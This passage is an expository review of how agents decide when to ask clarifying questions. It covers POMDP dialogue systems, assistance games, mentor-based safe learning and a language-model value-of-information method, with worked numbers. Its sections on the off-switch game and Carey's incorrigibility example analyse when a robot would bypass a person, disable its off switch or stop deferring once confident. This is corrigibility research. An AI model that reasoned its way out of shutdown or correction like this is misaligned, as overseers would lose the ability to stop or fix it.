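Roy and colleagues tried the approach on Florence Nightingale (Flo), a prototype robot for nursing homes. Flo could tell people the time, their medication schedule or what was on television, and could drive to the kitchen or the bedroom. The microphone was on the robot, some way from the person speaking, and picked up a lot of background noise. The model had 13 states, 16 observations and 20 actions, ten of them clarifying or confirming questions. In a sample dialogue, a correct action scored 100 and a confirmation scored -1, and the researchers penalised driving off by mistake more heavily than giving a wrong answer.

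The researchers compared an approximate POMDP policy with a conventional MDP policy, which treats the intent as known. Across 100 simulated dialogues, the average reward per dialogue was 230.7 for the POMDP policy and 49.7 for the MDP policy. The POMDP policy took longer to complete each request because it asked more questions. The simulator drew the users' intents and the recogniser's errors from the same model that the planner had used, so the noise was exactly the kind the POMDP policy was designed to handle.

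Three people then tried both versions on the robot itself.

| User | Errors per request, POMDP | Errors per request, MDP | Time per request, POMDP | Time per request, MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.63 | 1.42 |

The recogniser was much more accurate for the third user than for the second, and the POMDP policy had a smaller advantage with the third. This is expected in theory, because a POMDP reduces to an MDP when recognition is perfect. Three users are too few to establish the pattern, and Roy and colleagues call the test preliminary.

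Roy and colleagues also found the robot overcautious, because it kept asking for confirmation until it was almost certain. The rewards probably explain much of this. If a correct action earns 100, a wrong one loses 100 and a question loses 1, the stakes are 200, and under the rule p < 1 − c/L an agent with reliable answers should keep asking until it is 99.5% sure. Someone who wants to know what is on television would surely accept more risk. They suggested increasing the penalty with each further question.

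Williams describes a similar comparison from work with Young, in which a simulated traveller wanted to fly between two of three cities. The system gained 10 points for issuing the correct ticket, and lost 10 for a wrong one and 1 for each question. The POMDP policy did better than an MDP policy and three hand-written ones, and its lead over the MDP policy grew with the rate of recognition errors.

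### Why exact planning fails

Roy and colleagues could not compute the best policy for Flo's 13 states. They could compute it for a simplified version with seven states, but this took 729 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for their approximation. The exact policy earned the most reward on that smaller problem.

Finding the best policy is difficult because a plan has to specify what to do after every sequence of answers, so the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of questions. The voicemail system has two plans with no questions (save or delete), 6 with at most one question, 38 with at most two, 1,446 with at most three, and more than two million with at most four. Each plan's value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of "delete", like the lines for LookOut's three options, and the best policy chooses the plan whose line is highest at the current probability.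 Exact solvers reduce the computation by discarding lines that are never highest, but on larger problems too many remain.

*Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2001) describes a spoken tour guide for the Forbidden City in Beijing. Users could ask to visit a hall or a gate, or ask for its height or size. The state combined the user's request with whether the microphone was working and whether the system was overhearing someone else. The model had 40 states, 18 actions and 25 observations. This allows 18²⁶ two-step plans, more than 10³², and none of the exact algorithms could solve the problem.

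### Shortcuts that change what the agent asks

Approximations can also distort the value of asking. One shortcut, QMDP, assumes that the system will know the true state after its next action, whatever that action is. In the voicemail problem, this makes a question worth −1 + 5 = 4, however unreliable the answer. Suppose the system could also pause, with a reward of −0.5, and learn nothing. Under QMDP, the pause would be worth 4.5, so the system would choose it over asking. It would then pause forever, because each time it would expect its uncertainty to disappear by the next step.

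Zhang and colleagues saw something close to this in simulation. Their tour guide could ask the user to repeat a request (penalty 4), ask what they wanted (penalty 2), or state its guess and wait for a reaction (penalty 1). The table compares QMDP with a grid method, which estimates the value of acting at a sample of beliefs. Each method ran for 10,000 steps, once using its estimated values directly and once with an extra step of lookahead. With lookahead, the agent works out how each possible reply would change its belief before it applies those values.

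| Method | Asked the user | Stated a guess | Requests met | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 0 | 7,616 | 419 | −1,985 |
| QMDP with lookahead | 1,674 | 3,125 | 3,124 | 19,049 |
| Grid | 2,983 | 1,690 | 3,709 | 26,533 |
| Grid with lookahead | 3,545 | 1,068 | 3,952 | 28,986 |

Plain QMDP never asked an open question. It put off decisions by choosing whichever delaying action had the smallest penalty, and it met few requests. The extra lookahead improved performance considerably because it made the agent account for what it would learn from each reply. The grid method took the longest to compute but performed best, even when the researchers added more noise. When they instead reduced the penalty for wrong actions, the system received fewer yes-or-no answers (776 instead of 1,062), which suggests that it confirmed its guesses less often, as it should when mistakes matter less.

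For Flo, Roy and colleagues used a different approximation. They reduced each belief to its most likely state and its entropy, and planned as if only these mattered. This works when a robot tends to confuse only similar requests, such as two television channels. It can fail when two beliefs have the same entropy but call for different questions. Zhang and colleagues also point out that some of their states were equivalent, so entropy overstated the relevant uncertainty.

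### Scaling up to real callers

Even updating the belief becomes impossible if the system treats every combination of details separately. In Williams's example, a booking has four details, each with 1,000 possible values. That makes 10¹² possible intents, and a direct update would take on the order of 10⁴⁸ operations.

Researchers found two main ways round this. One was to track each detail separately, for instance by assuming that the date doesn't depend on the departure city. The other was to group intents until there was a reason to separate them. A voice dialler might start with everyone in the directory in one group, split off the people named Jason when it hears "Jason", and then split again on the surname. If there are too many groups, it merges the unlikely ones.

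Designers had the system choose an action using a few numbers that summarised its belief, such as the probability of the leading guess. They also shortened the list of actions. A weather service for N cities has 1 + 2N possible actions, because it can ask for the city, or confirm or submit any of them. Confirming an unlikely city is rarely useful, so the designer can keep only three actions: ask, confirm the leading city, or submit it. The policy then consists of thresholds on one probability, as it did for LookOut, but these thresholds take into account that the system can ask more questions later.

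The systems usually learnt such policies by trial and error instead of solving the equations. Young and colleagues estimate that two common methods needed around 100,000 dialogues, far more than real users would tolerate, so researchers built simulated users. But Williams cites studies in which a policy trained on an oversimplified simulated user did well with that user and badly with more realistic ones. He also reports that learnt policies completed more dialogues successfully than hand-written ones in trials with paid participants, which are better evidence than the early simulations.

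### What people still had to specify

The planning was automatic, but people first had to specify the problem. Flo's designers listed the possible intents and set the rewards and probabilities by hand, and they found that the policy was extremely sensitive to these choices. Zhang and colleagues wrote eleven small probability models of what users might say, relying largely on the developer's experience.

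Lison (2013), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, tried to learn the user model during the conversation. People told a small humanoid robot to walk about and move objects. There were 11 possible user intents and 37 possible robot actions. Lison gave the robot rules with unknown probabilities. One rule was that if the robot asks a user to confirm something they don't want, they will say no with some probability. The robot began with a vague estimate of each probability and refined it after every reply.

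Lison compared six such rules, with 14 unknown parameters in total, with an unstructured model that had 228. Averaged over 100 simulations, both improved with experience, but the rules improved much faster, and most of their parameters settled after a handful of dialogues. The simulated user was based on eight recorded conversations, about 50 minutes in all, so the test shows how quickly the robot could learn one fairly simple user model, but not how well the rules would fit new people.

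Lison still set the rewards by hand, and the robot planned only two steps ahead, enough for a question and the action that follows it. This is one-step lookahead in the sense used here. On the voicemail problem, a planner with that limit would save the message without asking.

Setting the rewards was perhaps the weakest part of the approach. According to Williams, practitioners tried different values until the policy looked reasonable. The rewards therefore reflect the designer's idea of a good conversation more than any measured burden on users, and a policy that is optimal for them may still ask too many or too few questions. By contrast, Horvitz and colleagues had asked people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption.

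A fixed list of intents causes a different problem, because the user may want something that isn't on it. *Augmenting Knowledge through Statistical, Goal-oriented Human-Robot Dialog* (Amiri, Bajracharya and colleagues, 2019) describes a delivery robot that was asked to take a drink to Dennis, who wasn't on its list of people. It first misheard the name as Alice and kept asking who the drink was for. After its uncertainty had risen and fallen many times, it concluded that the recipient was new and added Dennis to the list. An ordinary POMDP would have kept dividing its belief among the people already listed. The robot's designers still chose the other numbers themselves, including an 80% chance of understanding a word and penalties of 1 for a confirmation and 1.5 for an open question.

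Hand-written parts were still in use in 2023. *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (Idrees, Yun and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that watches someone make tea or wash their hands and asks about steps it is unsure of. In simulation, it asked 68% fewer questions than a version that always asked, though that version was 3% better at recognising the person's goal and 7% better at recognising their next step. The robot interpreted replies by looking for words such as "yeah" and "nope", and its model gave these words a 99% chance of being right. The researchers decided against using a large language model, partly because such models have no built-in connection to what the robot's sensors detect.

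Language models can now supply several of these parts. A model can suggest likely intents for a request that no designer foresaw, including a delivery to Dennis, and can word a question that distinguishes between them. It can interpret a reply like "the March one, I think" without a list of keywords, and it can play the user in a simulation. It can also supply the belief, with some correction, as in CATWAY, but people still have to decide what a mistake or a question costs. (Researchers working on assistance games go further and treat the user's rewards as part of the hidden state.)

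Language-model agents still need to plan their questions, but several current methods value only one question at a time. Ignoring later questions matters less when users type clear answers. If the voicemail system's question were perfectly reliable, asking it once would be worth 4 and would leave nothing more to ask. But one-step lookahead can fail even with perfectly reliable answers if each answer settles only part of the request. For example, an agent that needs both a date and a destination before it can book anything may calculate that neither question is worth asking alone.

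## Asking when the goal itself is unknown in assistance games

The designers of spoken dialogue systems set the rewards for a correct booking, a wrong booking and asking a question, so the system only had to find out which booking the caller wanted. In an *assistance game*, the agent's goal is to maximise the user's reward function, which only the user knows, so the agent also has to learn how bad a mistake would be.

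### One reward, known to one player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game for a human and a robot. The intent θ now stands for the human's whole reward function. θ and the starting state are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The robot has no goals of its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Because the reward is shared, both players gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, without a separate bonus for either activity.

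Once the robot has a model of how the human acts under each θ, it faces a POMDP like those of the dialogue systems. The hidden state includes θ, and each human action is an observation that the robot uses to update its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. Asking a question is another action the robot can take, and the human's answer is another observation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a POMDP can also represent the harder problem of choosing the best policies for both players together. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of θ. The robot can therefore act on the current state and its belief about θ, without storing the history of the game.

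What the robot learns from a person's choice depends heavily on how it models that person. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Working alone, someone whose θ is 0.52 would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If they do the same here, a robot that expects people to act as if it weren't there infers that they prefer paperclips. If all values of θ were equally likely at first, its average estimate of θ is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The person could instead make one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips. A robot that interprets this as near indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50.

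What a human's action reveals thus depends on what they would have done if they had different preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

Assistance games are hard to solve at a realistic size. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward functions, whereas its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which the same two players meet repeatedly.

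### Questions as steps in a plan

Rohin Shah, who led a 2020 paper on the benefits of assistance games, explained them on the podcast TalkRL using the example of a robot that has to bake Alice a pie. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her at the office. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie.

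Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 10, and a wrong one is worth 4. Guessing is worth 6 on average, so an answer that reveals the right filling has a VoI of 4, and the robot should ask if asking lowers the payoff by 1. The answer has no value for the decision about the crust. The robot would make the same crust whatever Alice said, so it has no reason to wait for her answer before starting on it.

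The usual alternative to an assistance game is reward learning, where one module estimates what the person wants and another then acts on that estimate. Such a system can't plan to act first and ask later, because it has finished learning by the time it acts. Shah and colleagues showed that the two approaches are equivalent when all communication comes before any action.

Separating the modules also leads to pointless questions. If a household robot's first module is designed only to learn the reward function, the robot might ask what time its owner likes dinner, then what colour they would paint the house, then where they would hide if Martians landed, because every answer provides some information about θ. An agent that plans with its uncertainty asks only when an answer might change its plan, so it would ask about dinner but not about Martians unless a landing looked likely. Its questions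 follow VoI rather than information gain, without anyone having to give it a rule for telling the two apart.

An agent may not need to ask at all if it can learn what the user wants by watching, which doesn't interrupt them. In another of Shah's examples, the robot sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl.

Language-model assistants, by contrast, have usually been trained on people's ratings of single replies. *AssistanceZero* argues that this discourages clarifying questions, because the model has to produce a highly rated reply straight away.

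### The off switch as a question

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a one-step assistance game to study when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, while being off is worth 0. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

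Acting is worth E[U] to the robot, the average of U under its belief. A person who knows U and chooses well allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the VoI formula with the person's decision as the answer, so Δ can't be negative as long as the person chooses well. Δ is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. The robot then has a reason to leave the switch working, even though nobody programmed it to value the switch.

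Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, stopping is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The person's decision has a VoI of 6, so the robot should defer if waiting for it costs less than that. (The original game has no cost of asking.)

People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, whatever U is, deferring is worth

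0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

When the person's error rate e is 10%, deferring is worth 4.6. Its value falls to zero at e = 6/14, or about 0.43, and above that the robot does better by switching itself off. At e = 0.5, the person's choices are no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth −1, halfway between the values of acting and stopping.

Good's theorem, by which a free answer can't hurt an ideal agent, doesn't rule out a negative value here. It applies to an agent that can disregard the answer, but the robot has to carry out the decision. If the robot could still refuse after being told to go ahead, asking would never be worth less than 0.

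Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which people are more often wrong when little is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, they would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12% of the time, which makes deferring worth about 3.4. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage becomes

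Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how fast the probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. The paper's example of when not to defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving.

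### When the agent is confident and wrong

The robot calculates all of these values from its own belief. The following table shows how they change when only the probability it gives to U being +10 varies.

| Agent's probability of +10 | Acting | Deferring | Advantage of deferring | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
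| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

An agent that is 99% sure estimates that deferring gains only 0.2. It will skip any question that lowers its payoff by more than that, and it will bypass a person who errs more than 2% of the time even when asking doesn't lower the payoff at all. If the true probability is 0.6 and asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the agent gets −2 on average by skipping the question instead of 5.5 by asking, a loss of 7.5. But the agent estimates that skipping it gains 0.3.

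Poor calibration was also a problem for the file-deletion threshold, but it is more serious here. In an assistance game, the agent accepts correction only because it is uncertain about the goal, so an error in its belief can also remove its reason to let anyone fix the error.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a robot can be unsure about θ and still gain nothing from an instruction. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot correctly treats both values of θ as equally likely. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates +54 instead of −50. This robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both higher than 1. An instruction can still give it information about θ but can't change its plan, so the instruction's VoI is exactly zero.

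The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and those games contribute −2.5 to the average payoff across all games. Each remaining game earns at most 2, so the average is negative whatever the person says. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on.

Carey then makes the robot shut down on command without calculating whether it should. The person can now order the safe action first and a shutdown afterwards. Working robots score 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. The problem returns if the robot can avoid reaching the state in which the switch works, because the faulty robot expects to gain by doing so. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. A large reward makes even working robots switch themselves off. If the reward equals what the robot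 would have expected by continuing, tiny side effects can decide its choice, such as a small gain from reusing the switch's parts.

### Deference that wears off

Even without a programming error, an assistance-game agent defers less as it learns. When it has no more to learn about U from a person, Δ is zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. If the agent has learnt the right reward function, it does no harm by deferring less, because it already knows what the person would say. But if its model never included the right reward function, more evidence may only make it more confident in a wrong one. It then stops deferring while the person still has something important to correct.

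The agent might also stop deferring earlier if it has another way to learn the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result relies on the person at the switch being the only source of information about the objective. Otherwise the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. In the numerical example, a person who errs 10% of the time makes deferring worth 4.6. A robot that could learn the sign of U perfectly by other means would prefer to bypass the person if the learning itself reduced utility by less than 1.4.

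Researchers have disagreed about whether this is a fault. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues for the view that it is a feature, and Carey for the view that it is a bug. An agent that knows better can serve people by overruling a mistaken instruction. But an agent with a wrong model has the same reason to overrule them, and neither agent can tell from its own calculation whether its model is right.

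*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when an attentive person would ask it to, under certain conditions. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. The second is restrictive because people are most useful as overseers when they have noticed something the agent missed.

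One reply is to give the agent a wider prior, so that it assigns some probability to its model being wrong. Suppose the agent that was 99% sure also allows a 5% chance that its model has failed, in which case the action would be worth −20. The total probability that the action is worth −20 rises to just under 6%, and the advantage of deferring rises from 0.2 to about 1.2. The agent would now ask even if asking reduced the value of the outcome by 0.5.

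But the agent would also ask more often when its model was fine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who makes a robot more or less uncertain than the evidence justifies. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty, and the loss from exaggerating it grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. Carey objects that designers would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. The shortcuts needed in practice could contain errors.

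An agent could also test its model before relying on it. Milli and colleagues propose that the agent obey the person for a fixed number of steps, then keep deferring unless its model has predicted the person's choices accurately. Carey describes an agent that would wrongly pass this test. It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action, appears to predict the person perfectly, and then always performs the bad one. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that still works when the rest of the system is badly wrong.

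### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

Other methods don't rely on the agent's best estimate of a question's value. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the best result under the worst of them. At any step, it may let a mentor act instead. With enough pessimism, the probability that the agent never causes an unprecedented kind of event can be as close to 1 as the designer likes. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

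The proof assumes that the set of models the agent considers includes the truth, or something close enough to make the agent cautious in the right places. Even a model the agent thinks unlikely can keep it from acting, so confidence is less likely to make it reckless, but this doesn't help with a danger that no model in the set represents. The agent is also a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power.

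Plaut and colleagues, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), define the payoff of each action as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, so small risks compound. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent never observes the payoffs and can learn about them only by asking a mentor, because trial and error could cause a catastrophe.

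They prove that, in general, an agent that asks only rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, their algorithm asks on a shrinking fraction of steps and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. Broadly, it asks when the situation is too different from those in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. An agent that is 99% sure of its guess about an unfamiliar file would still ask, because the rule depends on how new the situation is.

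This requires what they call local generalisation: the action the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as good in a similar situation as the action the mentor would take there. Someone also has to supply the measure of similarity. If it compares files by name and date, two drafts may look almost identical although the second is the only copy. An agent that has seen the mentor delete the first could then delete the second without asking.

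The 2024 result concerns only safety, and an agent can often stay safe by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), also by Plaut and colleagues, extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some states are impossible to leave. The agent's reward shortfall relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

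Neither paper requires the mentor to be optimal, but their guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be careless. Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 work gives a stronger guarantee, that the agent eventually earns the best possible reward, but it requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy's bound also avoids a weakness of the 2025 result, whose bound on lost reward gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The 2025 guarantee might therefore take impractically long to become useful for an agent that works with whole folders of documents.

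None of these methods assigns a penalty to each individual question. They limit how often the agent asks over a long period, and the agent does much of its asking early, when almost every situation is new. The mentor also has to be available before each risky step, but a user who has left an agent to work overnight isn't available.

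## A language-model agent that estimates the value of each question

Designers of spoken dialogue systems had to list the possible intents, model how users talk and set the rewards. Dong and colleagues instead get the user model and the belief about the user's intent from a language model. Their method needs no training. A program prompts an existing model for probabilities, uses them to calculate the VoI of several questions, and lets the agent ask the best one only if its value exceeds the burden of asking.

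### How the agent chooses a question

Each turn has five steps.

1. The model states a probability for each possible intent, given the conversation so far.
2. It writes a few closed questions (yes-no or multiple-choice), so that each has a short list of possible answers. In 20 Questions it writes five.
3. For each question, it predicts what a user with each intent would answer. Weighting these predictions by the belief gives the probability of each answer.
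4. The program adds the question and one imagined answer to the conversation, and the model states its probabilities again. This happens for every possible answer.
5. The program calculates the VoI of each question from these beliefs. If the highest VoI is above the cost c, the agent asks that question and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the agent is diagnosing a patient with abdominal pain. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. One candidate question is whether the patient has a fever.

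| Diagnosis | Belief now | Chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Irritable bowel syndrome | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Constipation | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Diagnosing appendicitis now is worth 5 points. If the agent asks its question first, the patient will say "yes" with probability 0.45, making the best diagnosis worth 8.9 points, or "no" with probability 0.55, making it worth 4.9. The average is 6.7 points, so the question's value of information (VoI) is 1.7, the gain over diagnosing now. This exceeds the 0.05-point penalty for asking, so the agent should ask.

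If a correct answer earned only 1 point, the fever question would have a VoI of 0.17, so the agent would still ask it if the penalty for asking were 0.05, but not if it were 0.20. With 10 points at stake, it would ask with either penalty.

The beliefs in the table follow Bayes' rule, but step 4 doesn't ensure that a language model's beliefs will. Suppose the model overreacts and puts 95% on appendicitis after "yes" and 70% on irritable bowel syndrome after "no". The calculated VoI would be 3.1, nearly twice the correct figure. These beliefs are also inconsistent with the agent's starting beliefs. *Martingale Score* (2025) explains that a coherent agent's future beliefs must average out to its present one. Here the "no" branch alone contributes 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.385 to the average for irritable bowel syndrome, more than the 0.30 the agent started with.

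### Tasks and rival methods

Dong and colleagues tested two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three tasks. The first was 20 Questions with mixed stakes. In the low-stakes version, the agent received a reward of 1 for identifying one of 100 animals. In the high-stakes version, it received a reward of 10 for identifying one of 15 diseases, in cases based on real conversations between doctors and patients.

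In the second task, the agent saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and had to choose among three new ones. Each flight had eight features, such as price and number of stops, and the agent could ask about the user's preferences. The third task used an adapted version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers removed details from the requests, so "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". Another model, GPT-4o, scored from 0 to 1 how well each purchase matched the intended product.

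The VoI agent was compared with four other methods. One never asked questions, one always asked a fixed number, and one let the model decide when it was ready to act. The fourth kept asking until the model's stated confidence in its best guess reached a threshold. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores after subtracting the penalty for its questions. For the fixed-number and threshold methods, it shows the results from the best-scoring setting.

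| Task and cost per question | VoI | Fixed number | Confidence cutoff | Model decides | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 11.49 | 10.26 | 0.70 |
| 20 Questions, 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 2.89 | 0.70 |
| Flights, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Flights, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| WebShop, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
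| WebShop, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The scores for 20 Questions match the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis. With 0.01 deducted per question, the VoI agent got 76% of animals and 78% of diagnoses right. That is worth 7.6 for the ten animal games and 7.8 for the diagnosis, or 15.4 in total, minus 1.26 for its questions. With the best confidence cutoff, 90%, the agent asked fewer questions but got only 59% of animals and 65% of diagnoses right.

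The VoI agent didn't have the highest score in that row. At such a low cost per question, an agent can do slightly better by asking all 20 questions in every animal game and ten, the maximum, in every diagnosis, but someone would have to know that in advance. At a cost of 0.05, the best fixed number was ten, and 20 questions scored only 6.00. The VoI agent came close to the best setting or beat it at both costs, and its designers only had to tell it the cost. On flights, it outscored every other method at both costs while asking at most 1.5 questions on average.

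According to Dong and colleagues, VoI matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. They don't list the 20, and their detailed results are a little less favourable. Across both models, three tasks and two costs, VoI does worse than the best tuned rival in three of 12 conditions: the first and last rows of the table, and WebShop at the higher cost with Gemini. The gaps are small, at most 0.02 on WebShop. In a later customer-service test, reported in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) found that an adapted rule comparing information gain with a cost threshold didn't reduce the burden on users. Their measure of that burden came to 30.7 with this rule and 29.5 when agents could ask freely.

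### Why a confidence cutoff needs retuning

As in the file example, the best cutoff depends on both the stakes and the cost. At a cost of 0.05, the formula 1 − c/L gives a cutoff of 95% for an animal and 99.5% for a diagnosis. At a cost of 0.20, the cutoffs fall to 80% and 98%. These figures are rough because each question in a real game resolves only part of the uncertainty.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives a simple example with an exact cutoff. One of several boxes holds a prize. The agent can check boxes before committing to one, but each check multiplies the prize by a factor γ. The best policy is to commit once some box has a probability above γ of holding the prize. If each check reduces the prize by a tenth, the cutoff is 90%, and if each check halves it, the cutoff is 50%.

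*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty for errors rose, as it should, since a larger penalty doesn't make an error more likely. The agent therefore has to account for the stakes separately when deciding whether to ask.

A cutoff may also need retuning for each model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tried cutoffs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on five models and two benchmarks, and none was best everywhere. On average, 0.25 and 0.5 did about equally well, and 0.75 did much worse. Even for one model and one cost, a fixed cutoff on the probability that a user needs help can fail. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that such a cutoff is guaranteed to be optimal only if the benefit of acting rises with that probability and the actions are otherwise alike. *Rational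 Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent that considers only its uncertainty may also overlook the chance that the user will correct it unprompted.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference with two games, both with the cost set to 0.05. In the animal game, the VoI agent stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent with a 90% cutoff would have continued to question 17 and made the same guess. In the diagnosis game, the agent with the 90% cutoff would have stopped at question nine and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The VoI agent continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation.

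The averages don't always follow this pattern. At the same cost, GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions per animal game under the VoI rule and 8.5 with the 90% cutoff, so VoI made it ask *more* when little was at stake. It also barely reacted when the cost per question was five times as high, asking 11.5 questions instead of 11.8. Gemini's response to the higher cost was closer to what the theory recommends. Its questions fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per animal game, but only from 7.6 to 7.0 per diagnosis.

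The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to cutoffs. The detailed results cover cutoffs of 50%, 70% and 90%, all well below the 99.5% that the simple formula gives for a diagnosis, so a higher cutoff might have narrowed the gap. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a cutoff, but someone still has to supply the cost and the rewards. They didn't test an agent that uses those values to calculate a separate cutoff for each game, which wouldn't need tuning either.

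### When questions become expensive

Dong and colleagues also ran Gemini on 20 Questions at five costs. They compared VoI with each rival method at the best of nine settings.

| Cost per question | VoI | Best rival | Rival's score | VoI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 90% confidence | 8.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 90% confidence | 6.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | Five questions | 3.65 | 1.36 |
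| 0.10 | 1.38 | 50% confidence | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

VoI's lead grows as the cost rises to 0.05, where it reaches the paper's headline figure of 1.36. That figure needs some caution, because the paper's detailed results for the same model, task and cost give VoI a score of 4.05 instead of 5.01. In those results, the best rival, the agent that let the model decide, scored 3.79, so VoI led by only 0.26. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ.

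At a cost of 0.10, VoI does worse than a low confidence cutoff, and at 0.20 it does worse than never asking. These two results don't fit Dong and colleagues' claim that the method adapts smoothly to the stated cost. They don't test why it lost, so the explanation that follows is inferred from their figures.

One-step lookahead probably doesn't explain the negative score, because it tends to lead to too few questions, as in the voicemail problem. A negative score means that the deductions for questions exceeded the rewards for correct answers, which suggests that the agent asked too many.

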